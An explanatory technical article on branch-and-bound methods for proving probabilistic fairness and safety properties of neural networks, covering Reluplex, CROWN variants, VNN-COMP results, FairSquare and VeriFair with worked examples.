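# Branch-and-bound verification of probabilistic fairness and safety properties of neural networks

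## What it means to verify a probability

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the entries of a loan application, and computes another list of numbers. Engineers usually judge a network by running it on examples. Neural network verification, a field of computer science, tries to prove statements about the network instead. Most of these statements are about every input in some region. Probabilistic verification deals with statements about how often something happens, for example that a bank's network approves women at at least 80% of the rate at which it approves men, or that a flight controller gives an unsafe command in at most 2% of situations. Branch-and-bound methods prove such statements by cutting the problem into pieces, trying to prove what the network does on each piece, and adding up the probabilities of the pieces where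 they succeed.

Much of this work concerns feedforward ReLU networks. These pass the input through a fixed sequence of layers, without loops. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector. A ReLU layer replaces every negative number by zero, so that ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A network with three linear layers is then the composition

net = L₃ ∘ ReLU ∘ L₂ ∘ ReLU ∘ L₁,

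which is the form that Wang and Tsiotras (2025) use in *BaB-prob*, for any number of layers. Verification starts once training has fixed the weights, so the same input always gives the same output. Any randomness has to come from the inputs.

### Two questions about one network

The network net(x) = 1 − 2·ReLU(x − 0.4), with one input x between 0 and 1, is small enough to check by hand. In this example, an output of at least 0 counts as safe.

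Worst-case verification checks whether net(x) ≥ 0 for every x between 0 and 1. This property fails because net(1) = −0.2. Probabilistic verification determines how likely a safe output is, which is defined only once x has a distribution. The output is safe exactly when x is at most 0.9. If all values of x are equally likely, the probability of a safe output is 0.9. If small values are more common, with density 2(1 − x), it is 0.99. A specification (the precise statement that a verifier has to prove or refute) that requires a probability of at least 95% is therefore false for this network under the uniform distribution but true under the second one.

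A worst-case verifier returns the same "no" for a network with one bad input as for a network that fails on half its inputs. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that this is too little information for choosing between models, improving training, or shielding, where a safeguard overrides a network's unsafe outputs. They propose counting the unsafe inputs.

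The two questions also differ mathematically. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) compares worst-case robustness to an optimisation problem and fairness to a counting problem. A worst-case verifier needs only the output's lowest value in the region, while a probabilistic verifier has to measure the whole set of inputs with acceptable outputs. Exact counting is generally harder than optimisation. Marzari and colleagues show that counting a network's violations is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of a Boolean formula. This result concerns the worst instances, so it does not determine which networks a verifier can handle in practice.

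### The general form

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, give a problem statement wide enough for both fairness and safety. (The paper appeared at the ICML conference under a slightly different title, *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*.) It has two levels:

pᵢ = P[gᵢ(x, net(x)) ≥ 0] for i = 1, …, v

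f(p₁, …, pᵥ) ≥ 0

Each gᵢ is a satisfaction function. It takes one input and the network's output on it, and its value is at least 0 exactly when the event of interest occurs. The number pᵢ is the probability of that event, and each pᵢ may have its own input distribution. The outer function f combines the probabilities into the specification. Both f and the gᵢ must consist of linear functions, multiplication, division and monotone functions such as ReLU, min and max. For these operations, a verifier can compute guaranteed bounds on the result from bounds on the arguments, a technique known as bound propagation.

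A verifier therefore does not need exact probabilities. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017) observed in *Quantifying Program Bias* that tight enough bounds on each probability can prove or disprove a fairness property defined by a ratio of probabilities.

Other papers state narrower versions of the problem. Wang and Tsiotras ask whether a single probability reaches a threshold η, which is the case v = 1 with f(p) = p − η. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a range guaranteed to contain the probability of a safe output. This range is enough to decide whether the probability reaches any threshold outside it. For example, a range of 0.95 to 0.97 proves that the probability is at least 0.9 and rules out that it is at least 0.98, but leaves open whether it is at least 0.96.

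Verifying Bayesian neural networks is a different problem because their weights follow a probability distribution. A network usually has far more weights than inputs, so this distribution has a much higher dimension than one over the inputs.

### A limit on unsafe outputs

For a safety specification, let g be at least 0 exactly when the output is unsafe, and let p be the probability of an unsafe output. The requirement "unsafe on at most 2% of inputs" becomes f(p) = 0.02 − p.

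Unsafe behaviour often means that several conditions hold at once, which the min function can express. The smaller of two numbers is at least 0 only if both are, so min(a, b) ≥ 0 means "a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0". Similarly, max(a, b) ≥ 0 means "a ≥ 0 or b ≥ 0".

One real example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for crewless aircraft whose neural networks each produce five scores. A network violates one of the standard safety properties when its first score is the largest, so g is the smallest of the four differences found by subtracting each of the other scores from the first. Boetius and colleagues bound the probability of this violation for several of the networks, under a uniform distribution over the situations that the property covers. For one network, the bounds after a minute of computing are 0.61% and 2.26%, which wouldn't settle whether it meets a 2% limit. After an hour they are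 1.12% and 1.75%, which shows that it does. The exact probability is 1.43%, which another tool took almost nine hours to compute.

### Demographic parity

Demographic parity is the requirement that the favourable-decision rate of a disadvantaged group be at least a set fraction γ of the advantaged group's rate:

P(yes | disadvantaged) / P(yes | advantaged) ≥ γ.

The usual γ is 0.8, after the "80% rule", a legal guideline against discrimination in hiring. Other definitions of fairness compete with this one.

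The general form has no conditional probabilities, but P(A | B) is simply P(A and B) / P(B). Substituting this on both sides of the ratio leaves four ordinary probabilities, and the specification becomes

f(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄) = (p₁·p₄)/(p₂·p₃) − γ ≥ 0.

For the encoding, suppose that the network gives a score for "yes" and a score for "no" and that the higher score wins. Let d be the "yes" score minus the "no" score, and let the input xₐ be 1 for a member of the advantaged group and 0 for everyone else. Boetius and colleagues then use these satisfaction functions:

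| Probability | Event | Satisfaction function |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | yes and disadvantaged | min(d, −xₐ) |
| p₂ | disadvantaged | −xₐ |
| p₃ | yes and advantaged | min(d, xₐ − 1) |
| p₄ | advantaged | xₐ − 1 |

A disadvantaged applicant with d = 0.7 counts towards p₁ because min(0.7, 0) = 0 in the first row, but does not count towards p₃ because min(0.7, −1) = −1 in the third row.

In an invented example, the disadvantaged group makes up 40% of the population, so p₂ = 0.4 and p₄ = 0.6. If a verifier has only bounded p₁ between 0.09 and 0.11 and p₃ between 0.20 and 0.22, the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.61 to 0.83, so the verifier cannot yet decide whether it meets a threshold of 0.8. Once the bounds narrow to 0.098–0.102 for p₁ and 0.208–0.212 for p₃, the ratio is at most 0.74, so the verifier has refuted parity without computing the exact ratio.

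Leaving the protected attribute out of a program's input does not guarantee demographic parity. Albarghouthi and colleagues illustrate this with a toy hiring program that sees only the rank of an applicant's college (lower is better) and years of experience. It hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone whose years of experience minus college rank exceed −5. In their model of the population, members of the minority attend colleges ranked five places lower on average and are otherwise like everyone else. A hand calculation from the model's normal distributions gives hiring rates of roughly 9% for the minority and 19% for the rest, and their tool proves that the ratio of the two rates is below the required 0.9. They then repair the program by multiplying years of experience by five in the hiring rule, and the tool proves that the ratio exceeds 0.9. Demographic parity constrains only this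 ratio, so the repaired program can satisfy it by hiring most applicants in both groups, about 82% of the minority and 87% of the rest by the same hand calculation.

### Tests, samples and proofs

An auditor could also run a network on 10,000 past applications and compute the ratio from the results. The ratio would be exact, but only for those 10,000 people. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness as a Program Property*, object that defining fairness relative to a concrete dataset leaves open whether the dataset represents the population. They replace the dataset with a population model, a short program that generates random applicants. They imagine a government agency publishing such a model, perhaps based on census data, so that employers could prove their software fair under it. A proof over the model covers applicants who appear in no dataset, but its relevance to real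 applicants depends on how accurately the model represents the population.

A network that fails on 0.1% of inputs has about a 37% chance of passing 1,000 random tests without a failure. Even if it passes them all, the claim that its failure rate is below 0.1% is false.

A verifier is sound if every verdict it gives is certain to be correct. The one-hour bounds on the ACAS Xu network are sound in this sense, so there is no chance that the true rate is above 1.75%. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound.

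A probably sound verifier uses random samples, and its verdict is correct with a stated confidence. Bastani and colleagues write the guarantee as Pr[Ŷ = Y] ≥ 1 − Δ, where Y is the true answer, Ŷ is the verifier's answer and Δ is the permitted chance of error. For the same ACAS Xu network, one sampling tool took 65 seconds to establish with 99.9% confidence that the violation rate is at most 3.61%. Out of a thousand independent statements at that confidence, up to one would be wrong on average.

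Boetius and colleagues prefer bounds that hold with certainty for high-risk uses. The practical difference between such bounds and sampling can be very small, however, because a modest increase in samples greatly reduces the chance of error. When Bastani and colleagues checked a network that classifies hand-drawn sketches, they needed 14,000 samples for an error chance of 10⁻⁵ and 28,000 for 10⁻¹⁰. Sampling also works on any network that a computer can run.

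A verifier is complete if it reaches a verdict in finite time on every problem in its class. The class usually has to exclude ties, where the true value equals the threshold. If the threshold and the true parity ratio are both exactly 0.8, a verifier can narrow its bounds to 0.79 and 0.81, then to 0.799 and 0.801, and so on without ever reaching a verdict. Boetius and colleagues therefore prove completeness only for problems in which f is not exactly 0 and each gᵢ equals 0 with probability zero. They regard this as a mild restriction, because a user can always require f to be slightly more than 0. The parity encoding as written violates the second condition, since −xₐ is exactly 0 for every disadvantaged applicant, but replacing the two expressions with ½ − xₐ and xₐ − ½ fixes this and picks out the same people. Sampling also has trouble with ties. Bastani and colleagues set the fairness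 threshold for the sketch network almost exactly at its true ratio, and their tool had no answer after 96 hours.

Wang and Tsiotras define completeness more narrowly, as declaring every true statement true. This definition alone does not restrict what a verifier does with false statements.

A sound method can easily be incomplete. Consider net(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.5, which equals 0.5 for every x between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, bounds each term separately. Both ReLU terms lie between 0 and 1, so the computed bounds on the output are −0.5 and 1.5, which leave open whether the output is ever negative. If the verifier splits the input range at x = 0.5 and bounds the output on each half, the bounds become 0 and 1 on both halves, which proves that the output is never negative.

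## Branch and bound for worst-case properties, from 2017

Branch and bound works by splitting a range of inputs and bounding the output on each part, as in the example of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.5. Researchers first built verifiers this way for worst-case properties. They later reused the search loop, the bounding methods and some of the software in probabilistic verifiers.

### Reluplex and the hardness of verification

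A ReLU neuron is either on, when it passes its input through unchanged, or off, when it outputs zero. If a verifier fixes the state of every neuron, the network becomes a linear function, and linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints) can determine whether the property holds for the inputs that produce those states. But a network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

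Earlier dedicated tools could verify only tiny networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks with 300 neurons by delaying the choice of whether each neuron is on or off. It uses the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, to search for an input that violates the property. During the search, a neuron's output value may temporarily differ from the ReLU of its input value. Reluplex repairs these mismatches one at a time, and splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing the same neuron five times. It also tightens the bounds on each neuron's input as it goes, and a neuron needs no split if its bounds show that the input must be positive or must be negative. Katz and colleagues found that after splits on about 10% of the neurons, the bounds often determined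 whether each of the others was on or off.

They compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours. CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and the optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the underlying problem is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether a ReLU network has any input for which the input and output meet given linear conditions, such as the conditions that describe a violation. Checking a proposed input is easy, since it only takes one run of the network. To show that finding one can be hard, they translate 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each consisting of three statements joined by "or". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a clause with the statements q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

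y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one statement is true and 0 if all three are false. The network computes "not x" as 1 − x and adds up the values y of all the clauses. For a list of n clauses, the total is n exactly when the chosen values satisfy every clause. Because network inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, the full proof adds neurons that rule out all inputs except those very close to 0 or 1.

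A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Like the #P result for counting violations, this result is about the hardest instances. Many real networks are much easier, which is why branch and bound is useful.

### ACAS Xu and property φ₂

The main test for Reluplex was ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for crewless aircraft. Its developers first stored the system's decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a size that was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 neural networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes, to replace the table.

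Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The system chooses which of the 45 networks to use based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Every network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn is needed) and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

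Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, φ₁ to φ₁₀. Property φ₂ applies when the intruder is far away and much slower than the system's own aircraft. It requires that "clear of conflict" never has the highest score, which marks the worst option. Boetius and colleagues bounded the violation rate of φ₂ for one of the networks.

Reluplex proved φ₂ for one network and found a violation in each of 35 others, taking about 39 minutes on average per violation. Katz and colleagues report that these violations were acceptable behaviour. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advice, so after a turn they may still give "clear of conflict" a bad score even though the intruder is far away. Because so many networks violate it, φ₂ is a natural test for tools that measure a violation rate.

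### The search loop

In 2018, Shiqi Wang and colleagues at Columbia University published ReluVal, a verifier that repeatedly halves the box of possible inputs instead of splitting the neurons. In a 2020 journal paper, Rudy Bunel and colleagues described Reluplex and several other verifiers as forms of branch and bound that differ in how they choose a branch, bound the output on it and split it.

Suppose that the property is g ≥ 0 for every input in a box. The loop, in the form that Boetius and colleagues give, keeps a list of unsettled branches, which at first contains only the whole box:

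1. Select a branch from the list.
2. Compute bounds ℓ and u such that ℓ ≤ g ≤ u everywhere on the branch.
3. If ℓ ≥ 0, the property holds on the whole branch, so remove it from the list (this is called pruning). If u < 0, every input in the branch is a counterexample, so stop and report a violation.
4. Otherwise, split the branch and put the parts on the list.

If the list becomes empty, the verifier has proved the property. A probabilistic verifier can use nearly the same loop, but it continues after finding a bad branch because it has to add up the probabilities of the settled branches.

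A network with two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, shows how this works:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

f = 0.5 − h₁ − h₂

The property is f ≥ 0.

Interval arithmetic can supply the bounds. The lower bound of a weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b uses the smallest value of each input with a positive weight and the largest value of each input with a negative weight. The upper bound uses the opposite choices. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so if its input lies between ℓ and u, its output lies between ReLU(ℓ) and ReLU(u).

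Over the whole square, both x₁ + x₂ − 1 and x₁ − x₂ lie between −1 and 1. Both h₁ and h₂ therefore lie between 0 and 1, and f lies between −1.5 and 0.5. These bounds settle nothing, so the verifier splits the square:

| x₁ | x₂ | Interval bounds on f | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1.5 to 0.5 | split x₁ |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | split x₂ |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1.5 to 0.5 | split x₂ |
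| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | safe |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | safe |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 0.5 | undecided |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | −1 to 0.5 | undecided |

In the first safe box, x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, so the first neuron is off. The second neuron outputs at most 0.5, so f is at least 0. In the second safe box, the second neuron is off and the first outputs at most 0.5, so f is again at least 0.

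The property is false in the right half of the square. At the input (1, 0.5), both neurons output 0.5, so f = −0.5. A search that relies only on bounds has to keep splitting until it reaches a box such as 0.875 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0.5 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.625, where the upper bound on f is −0.125. Many verifiers save this work by first looking for a violation, either by running the network on random inputs or by following its slope towards lower outputs.

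### CROWN

The true minimum of f on the square is −0.5, but interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −1.5. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately. The first neuron outputs 1 only if x₂ = 1, and the second outputs 1 only if x₂ = 0, so they can't both output 1 at the same input.

CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps track of such connections by bounding the network's output with linear functions of the input. The weighted sums in a network are already linear, so only the ReLU neurons need replacing. Let z be a neuron's input and let ℓ and u be bounds on it. If u ≤ 0, the neuron is off and its output is exactly 0. If ℓ ≥ 0, it is on and its output is exactly z. A neuron is unstable if ℓ < 0 < u, since the bounds leave both states possible. CROWN then encloses it between two lines:

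αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from height 0 at z = ℓ to height u at z = u. The lower line passes through the origin with slope α.

In the two-input network, both neurons are unstable with ℓ = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. This gives

h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2

h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2.

Because f subtracts h₁ and h₂, upper bounds on them produce a lower bound on f:

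f ≥ 0.5 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = −x₁.

The x₂ terms cancel, which cannot happen in interval arithmetic. The minimum of −x₁ on the square is −1, so CROWN proves f ≥ −1.

An upper bound on f uses the lower lines, so it depends on their slopes α. With α = 0 for both neurons, the bound is f ≤ 0.5, which is the true maximum. With α = 1 for both, the bound is f ≤ 1.5 − 2x₁, which is weaker and can be as high as 1.5. The verifier α-CROWN, a later refinement, therefore adjusts the slopes step by step to tighten the final bounds.

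A deeper network requires more work because the lines for each neuron depend on bounds for its input. CROWN computes these bounds one layer at a time. For each layer, it substitutes the linear bounds of the earlier layers until only the network's inputs remain, then takes the lowest and highest values over the box.

No choice of slopes can raise the lower bound of −1 in the example, since only the upper lines affect it. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, discuss this general limit on methods that enclose each neuron separately. Bounding several neurons together can give a tighter result. On the unit square, checking each combination of on and off shows that h₁ + h₂ is never more than x₁, so f ≥ 0.5 − x₁ ≥ −0.5, which is the true minimum. Computing joint bounds for every neuron takes a lot of computation, so Shmuel and Katz do it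 only for a selected few. When they added this to Marabou, an established verifier, it solved 49% more robustness queries on networks that recognise handwritten digits, in 17% less time.

### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits but rarely remove the need for them. A verifier can split the box of inputs, as ReluVal does, or split an unstable neuron, as Reluplex does. Splitting a neuron with pre-activation z creates one branch for the inputs with z ≥ 0 and another for those with z ≤ 0. The neuron is linear on each branch, so its relaxation error disappears.

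For the two-input network, three such branches are enough to find the exact minimum:

- If the first neuron is off, then h₁ = 0, and CROWN's upper line for the second neuron gives f ≥ −(x₁ − x₂)/2, which is at least −0.5.
- If the first neuron is on and the second is off, then f = 1.5 − x₁ − x₂, which is at least −0.5.
- If both are on, then f = 1.5 − 2x₁, which is again at least −0.5.

Input splitting with CROWN never proves that f ≥ −0.5. The corner (1, 0) lies on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, where the first neuron switches on, so every box around that corner contains inputs on both sides of the line. For a small box with sides of length s at the corner, CROWN's lower bound is −0.5 − s/2. Repeatedly halving the box brings this bound arbitrarily close to −0.5, but the bound never reaches it. The property f ≥ −0.5 is therefore a tie that can keep a verifier running forever, while f ≥ −0.51 takes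 only finitely many splits to prove.

The two kinds of split differ more when a network has many inputs. Cutting each of 5 inputs in half once produces 32 boxes, but doing so for the 3,072 colour values of a 32-by-32-pixel image would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Each cut also achieves less when there are more inputs. If a neuron adds up n inputs with equal weights and equal ranges, halving the range of one input narrows the range of the sum by a fraction 1/(2n), which is 10% for 5 inputs but less than 0.02% for 3,072. Splitting the neuron removes its relaxation error however many inputs it has.

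Neuron splitting can still produce up to 2ᵏ branches for k unstable neurons. It works best when the region of inputs is small enough for most neurons to be stable, which is common in robustness queries about tiny changes to an image. For a network with few inputs and hundreds of unstable neurons, input splitting is often the better choice. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, follows this pattern. Its developers write in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, that it can split the inputs of smaller networks but splits the neurons of larger ReLU networks. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, splits inputs and neurons at once.

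A branch from neuron splitting is the part of a box that satisfies conditions such as x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≤ 0. Minimising a linear bound over the whole box would include inputs outside the branch and could give a needlessly low result. β-CROWN addresses this by adding the conditions to the bound. Suppose that f ≥ L(x) and z ≤ 0 on the branch. Then f ≥ L(x) + βz also holds there for any β ≥ 0, because βz is never positive. A well-chosen β makes the new expression larger at inputs outside the branch, which can raise its minimum over the box. This takes only slightly more computation than plain CROWN and avoids solving a linear program for every branch.

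### Parallel search and the current leaders

CROWN consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly and for many branches at once. In 2021, Kaidi Xu and colleagues built a verifier that takes branches from the list in batches, bounds them together on a GPU and splits on neurons. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines this parallel search with adjustable slopes and the β terms. It also adds cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that tighten the bounds, and uses integer programming for some smaller networks.

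Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. A query consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each incorrect one. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each set of queries receives 100. The table gives the scores in the main track, out of 1,600 in 2025 and 2,400 in 2026.

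| Verifier | 2025 score | 2026 score |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 |

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observed that the best tools seemed to be converging on GPU-based linear bounds with branch and bound. The 2026 results fit this observation. The newcomer Vibecheck combines this approach with several older techniques. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

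One 2026 entry, SuperSimple, gives a rough idea of how much branching contributes. This deliberately basic tool searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN bounds without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982. The tools differ in more than branching, since α,β-CROWN has other ways of tightening its bounds and ran on a GPU, while SuperSimple ran without one.

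The 2026 competition still included the ACAS Xu networks, with 186 queries and a limit of 116 seconds for each. Across the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries. Many other queries are harder, though. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries for six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. Even with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each query, 2,994 remained unsettled, including 14% of the queries for one network.

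The competition also tests whether the tools' answers are right, which is difficult because nobody knows the correct answer to most queries. The organisers can detect a false proof if another tool finds a valid counterexample, but may otherwise miss it. The competition therefore includes some queries with known answers. One set consists of 100 random 3-SAT problems translated into ReLU networks, with constructions similar to those in the proof by Katz and colleagues. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, one for α,β-CROWN, and none for Vibecheck or PyRAT.

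Rounding is a further problem because most proofs treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, while computers round at every step. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and its developers acknowledged that their safeguards did not guarantee soundness. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample whose output falls short of violating the property by at most 0.0001 still earns full points, but it cannot overturn another tool's proof.

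## The first probabilistic verifiers, 2017 to 2020

By 2013, researchers were building tools to prove probabilistic properties of ordinary programs. Between 2016 and 2020, they developed verifiers for the fairness of trained classifiers and for the behaviour of neural networks on random inputs.

The two-input network from the previous section is a useful test case for these verifiers. Its output is f = 0.5 − h₁ − h₂, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and an output of at least 0 counts as safe. If inputs are uniformly distributed over the unit square, the probability of a safe output is the area of the safe region. Every input with x₁ above 0.75 is unsafe, which is a strip of area 0.25. Between x₁ = 0.5 and x₁ = 0.75, two triangles with a total area of 0.0625, one at the top of the square and one at the bottom, are also unsafe. The probability of a safe output is 1 − 0.25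 − 0.0625 = 0.6875.

### Adding up boxes

Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *FairSquare*, presented the first tool that automatically proves a program fair or unfair, having outlined it a year earlier. FairSquare translates the population model and the decision program into a single logical formula φ. In the hiring example, φ could describe every combination of ethnicity score, college rank and experience that produces a majority applicant whom the program hires. These combinations form a region in three dimensions. The probability of hitting the region is its volume, weighted by the probability densities pᵢ of the random draws:

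P(φ) = ∫ p₁(x₁) · … · pₙ(xₙ) dx, taken over the region φ.

This integral is hard to compute for an irregular region but easy for a box. Because the model draws its random values independently, the probability of a box with sides from lᵢ to uᵢ is a product of one-dimensional probabilities,

P(box) = (F₁(u₁) − F₁(l₁)) · … · (Fₙ(uₙ) − Fₙ(lₙ)),

where Fᵢ(x) is the probability that the i-th draw is at most x. Attributes can still depend on each other, since the model can combine the draws afterwards, as when it adds five places to the college rank of minority applicants.

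FairSquare fills the region with boxes that don't overlap, and their total probability is a lower bound on P(φ). To find the boxes, it uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula that contains arithmetic, or proves that none exist. (SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories".) The unknowns are the edges of the box, and the formula is

lᵢ < uᵢ for every i, and every x with lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for all i satisfies φ.

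For example, for the region x ≥ y ≥ 0, the second condition reduces to l_y ≥ 0 and l_x ≥ u_y. The box with x from 5 to 7 and y from 0 to 5 meets both requirements.

The search repeats four steps:

1. Use the solver to find a box inside the region.
2. Extend the box in one dimension at a time, as far as the region allows.
3. Add the probability of the box to the total.
4. Add a condition to the formula that keeps later boxes from overlapping this one.

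Running the same search on "not φ" gives a lower bound on the probability of missing the region, and so an upper bound on P(φ). A fairness ratio contains four probabilities, so FairSquare keeps eight totals, two for each. It stops when both bounds on the ratio are on the same side of the threshold.

The solver could keep returning boxes with almost no probability. To prevent this, FairSquare approximates each density by a step function, which the solver can handle with linear arithmetic. It first looks for boxes whose probability under this approximation is above a threshold, and lowers the threshold when it finds no more. It uses the approximation only to guide the search and computes the totals from the true densities, so the bounds remain sound.

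On the two-input network, the largest safe box is the left half of the square, with probability 0.5. The next covers x₁ from 0.5 to 0.75 and x₂ from 0.25 to 0.75, and adds 0.125. One unsafe box covers the strip of area 0.25. These three boxes therefore prove that the probability of safety is between 0.625 and 0.75.

Further progress is slow because the remaining area consists of four triangles along slanted boundaries. The largest box that fits in each triangle covers half of it and leaves two smaller triangles, so the first halving of the gap between the bounds takes 4 boxes and each later halving takes twice as many as the one before. Narrowing the gap from 0.125 to less than 0.001 takes 508 more boxes.

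Each of these boxes requires at least one call to the solver, and the calls are slow because the formula contains the whole decision program, including the on/off choice for every ReLU neuron. The formula also grows with every box, since a new box must lie entirely to one side of each earlier box in at least one dimension. With n dimensions, the solver has 2n alternatives to consider for every earlier box.

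In *Quantifying Program Bias*, Albarghouthi and colleagues trained 11 small classifiers on census data to choose between a high and a low salary. They added two modified versions and tested all 13 programs under three population models. A program was fair if women received the high salary at more than 85% of the men's rate. FairSquare solved 32 of the 39 problems, proving fairness in 21 and unfairness in 11. The table shows results for a population model in which some attributes influence others. The search had a limit of 900 seconds.

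| Program | Solver calls | Search time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree with 4 conditions | 12 | 2 s | unfair |
| Decision tree with 44 conditions | 113 | 179 s | unfair |
| Network with 2 inputs and 1 hidden neuron | 466 | 456 s | fair |
| Network with 2 inputs and 2 hidden neurons | 238 | 237 s | fair |
| Network with 3 inputs and 2 hidden neurons | 34 | over 900 s | undecided |

For the three-input network, a call took about 26 seconds on average, and the final bounds on the ratio were 0.00 and 5.24. Slanted boundaries also caused trouble in a program without neurons, a linear classifier with six inputs whose decision boundary is a single flat surface. Under the simplest population model, FairSquare made 634 calls and could only show that the classifier's ratio was between 0.02 and 35.3.

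FairSquare was more useful for smaller programs. It proved a four-input linear classifier unfair under two of the three population models. Albarghouthi and colleagues then moved the decision boundary in favour of women, and FairSquare proved the new version fair under all three. The change lowered the classifier's accuracy on its training data from 79% to 78%.

In their 2016 paper, Albarghouthi and colleagues suggest also using the boxes as a certificate after the search. Someone who distrusts the tool can check that each box lies in the correct region and add up the probabilities again.

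### Sampling until the answer is clear

VeriFair, the sampling tool of Bastani and colleagues, draws random applicants from the population model, runs the decision program on them and compares the approval rates of the two groups. It doesn't analyse the program itself. The difficulty is knowing when it has sampled enough applicants to stop.

For a fixed number of samples n, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an observed rate μ̂ is more than ε away from the true rate μ:

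P(|μ̂ − μ| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

But a verifier can't choose the number of samples n in advance, because the number needed depends on how close the true ratio is to the threshold. If it checks the result after every sample and stops as soon as the answer looks clear, an unlucky run of samples could give a wrong answer at any of thousands of checks, while the inequality bounds the probability of error at only one.

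An adaptive concentration inequality covers all of these checks together. A simple version splits the permitted chance of error δ among them, with a share of δ/(n(n + 1)) for the check after n samples. The shares add up to δ. Setting the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality equal to each share gives the margin

ε(n) = √( ln(2n(n + 1)/δ) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed rate is within this margin of the true rate at every check. VeriFair uses the same principle with a sharper inequality from Zhao and colleagues (2016).

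Suppose the program approves 30% of the sampled women and 35% of the sampled men. Once the margin for both rates is 0.01, the true ratio must be at least 0.29/0.36, or about 0.806, which is enough to prove that it meets a threshold of 0.8. The simple formula requires about 246,000 samples from each group for a total error chance of 10⁻¹⁰, and about 186,000 for 10⁻⁵. The difference is small because δ appears only inside a logarithm.

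This approach could verify much larger networks. VeriFair was faster than FairSquare on each of the 12 largest problems in FairSquare's benchmark, where the largest neural network had 37 parameters (weights and added constants). The network for hand-drawn sketches had about 16 million parameters and was recurrent, meaning that it processes a sequence step by step and therefore contains loops. VeriFair reached a verdict on it in 697 seconds, with at most a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of error.

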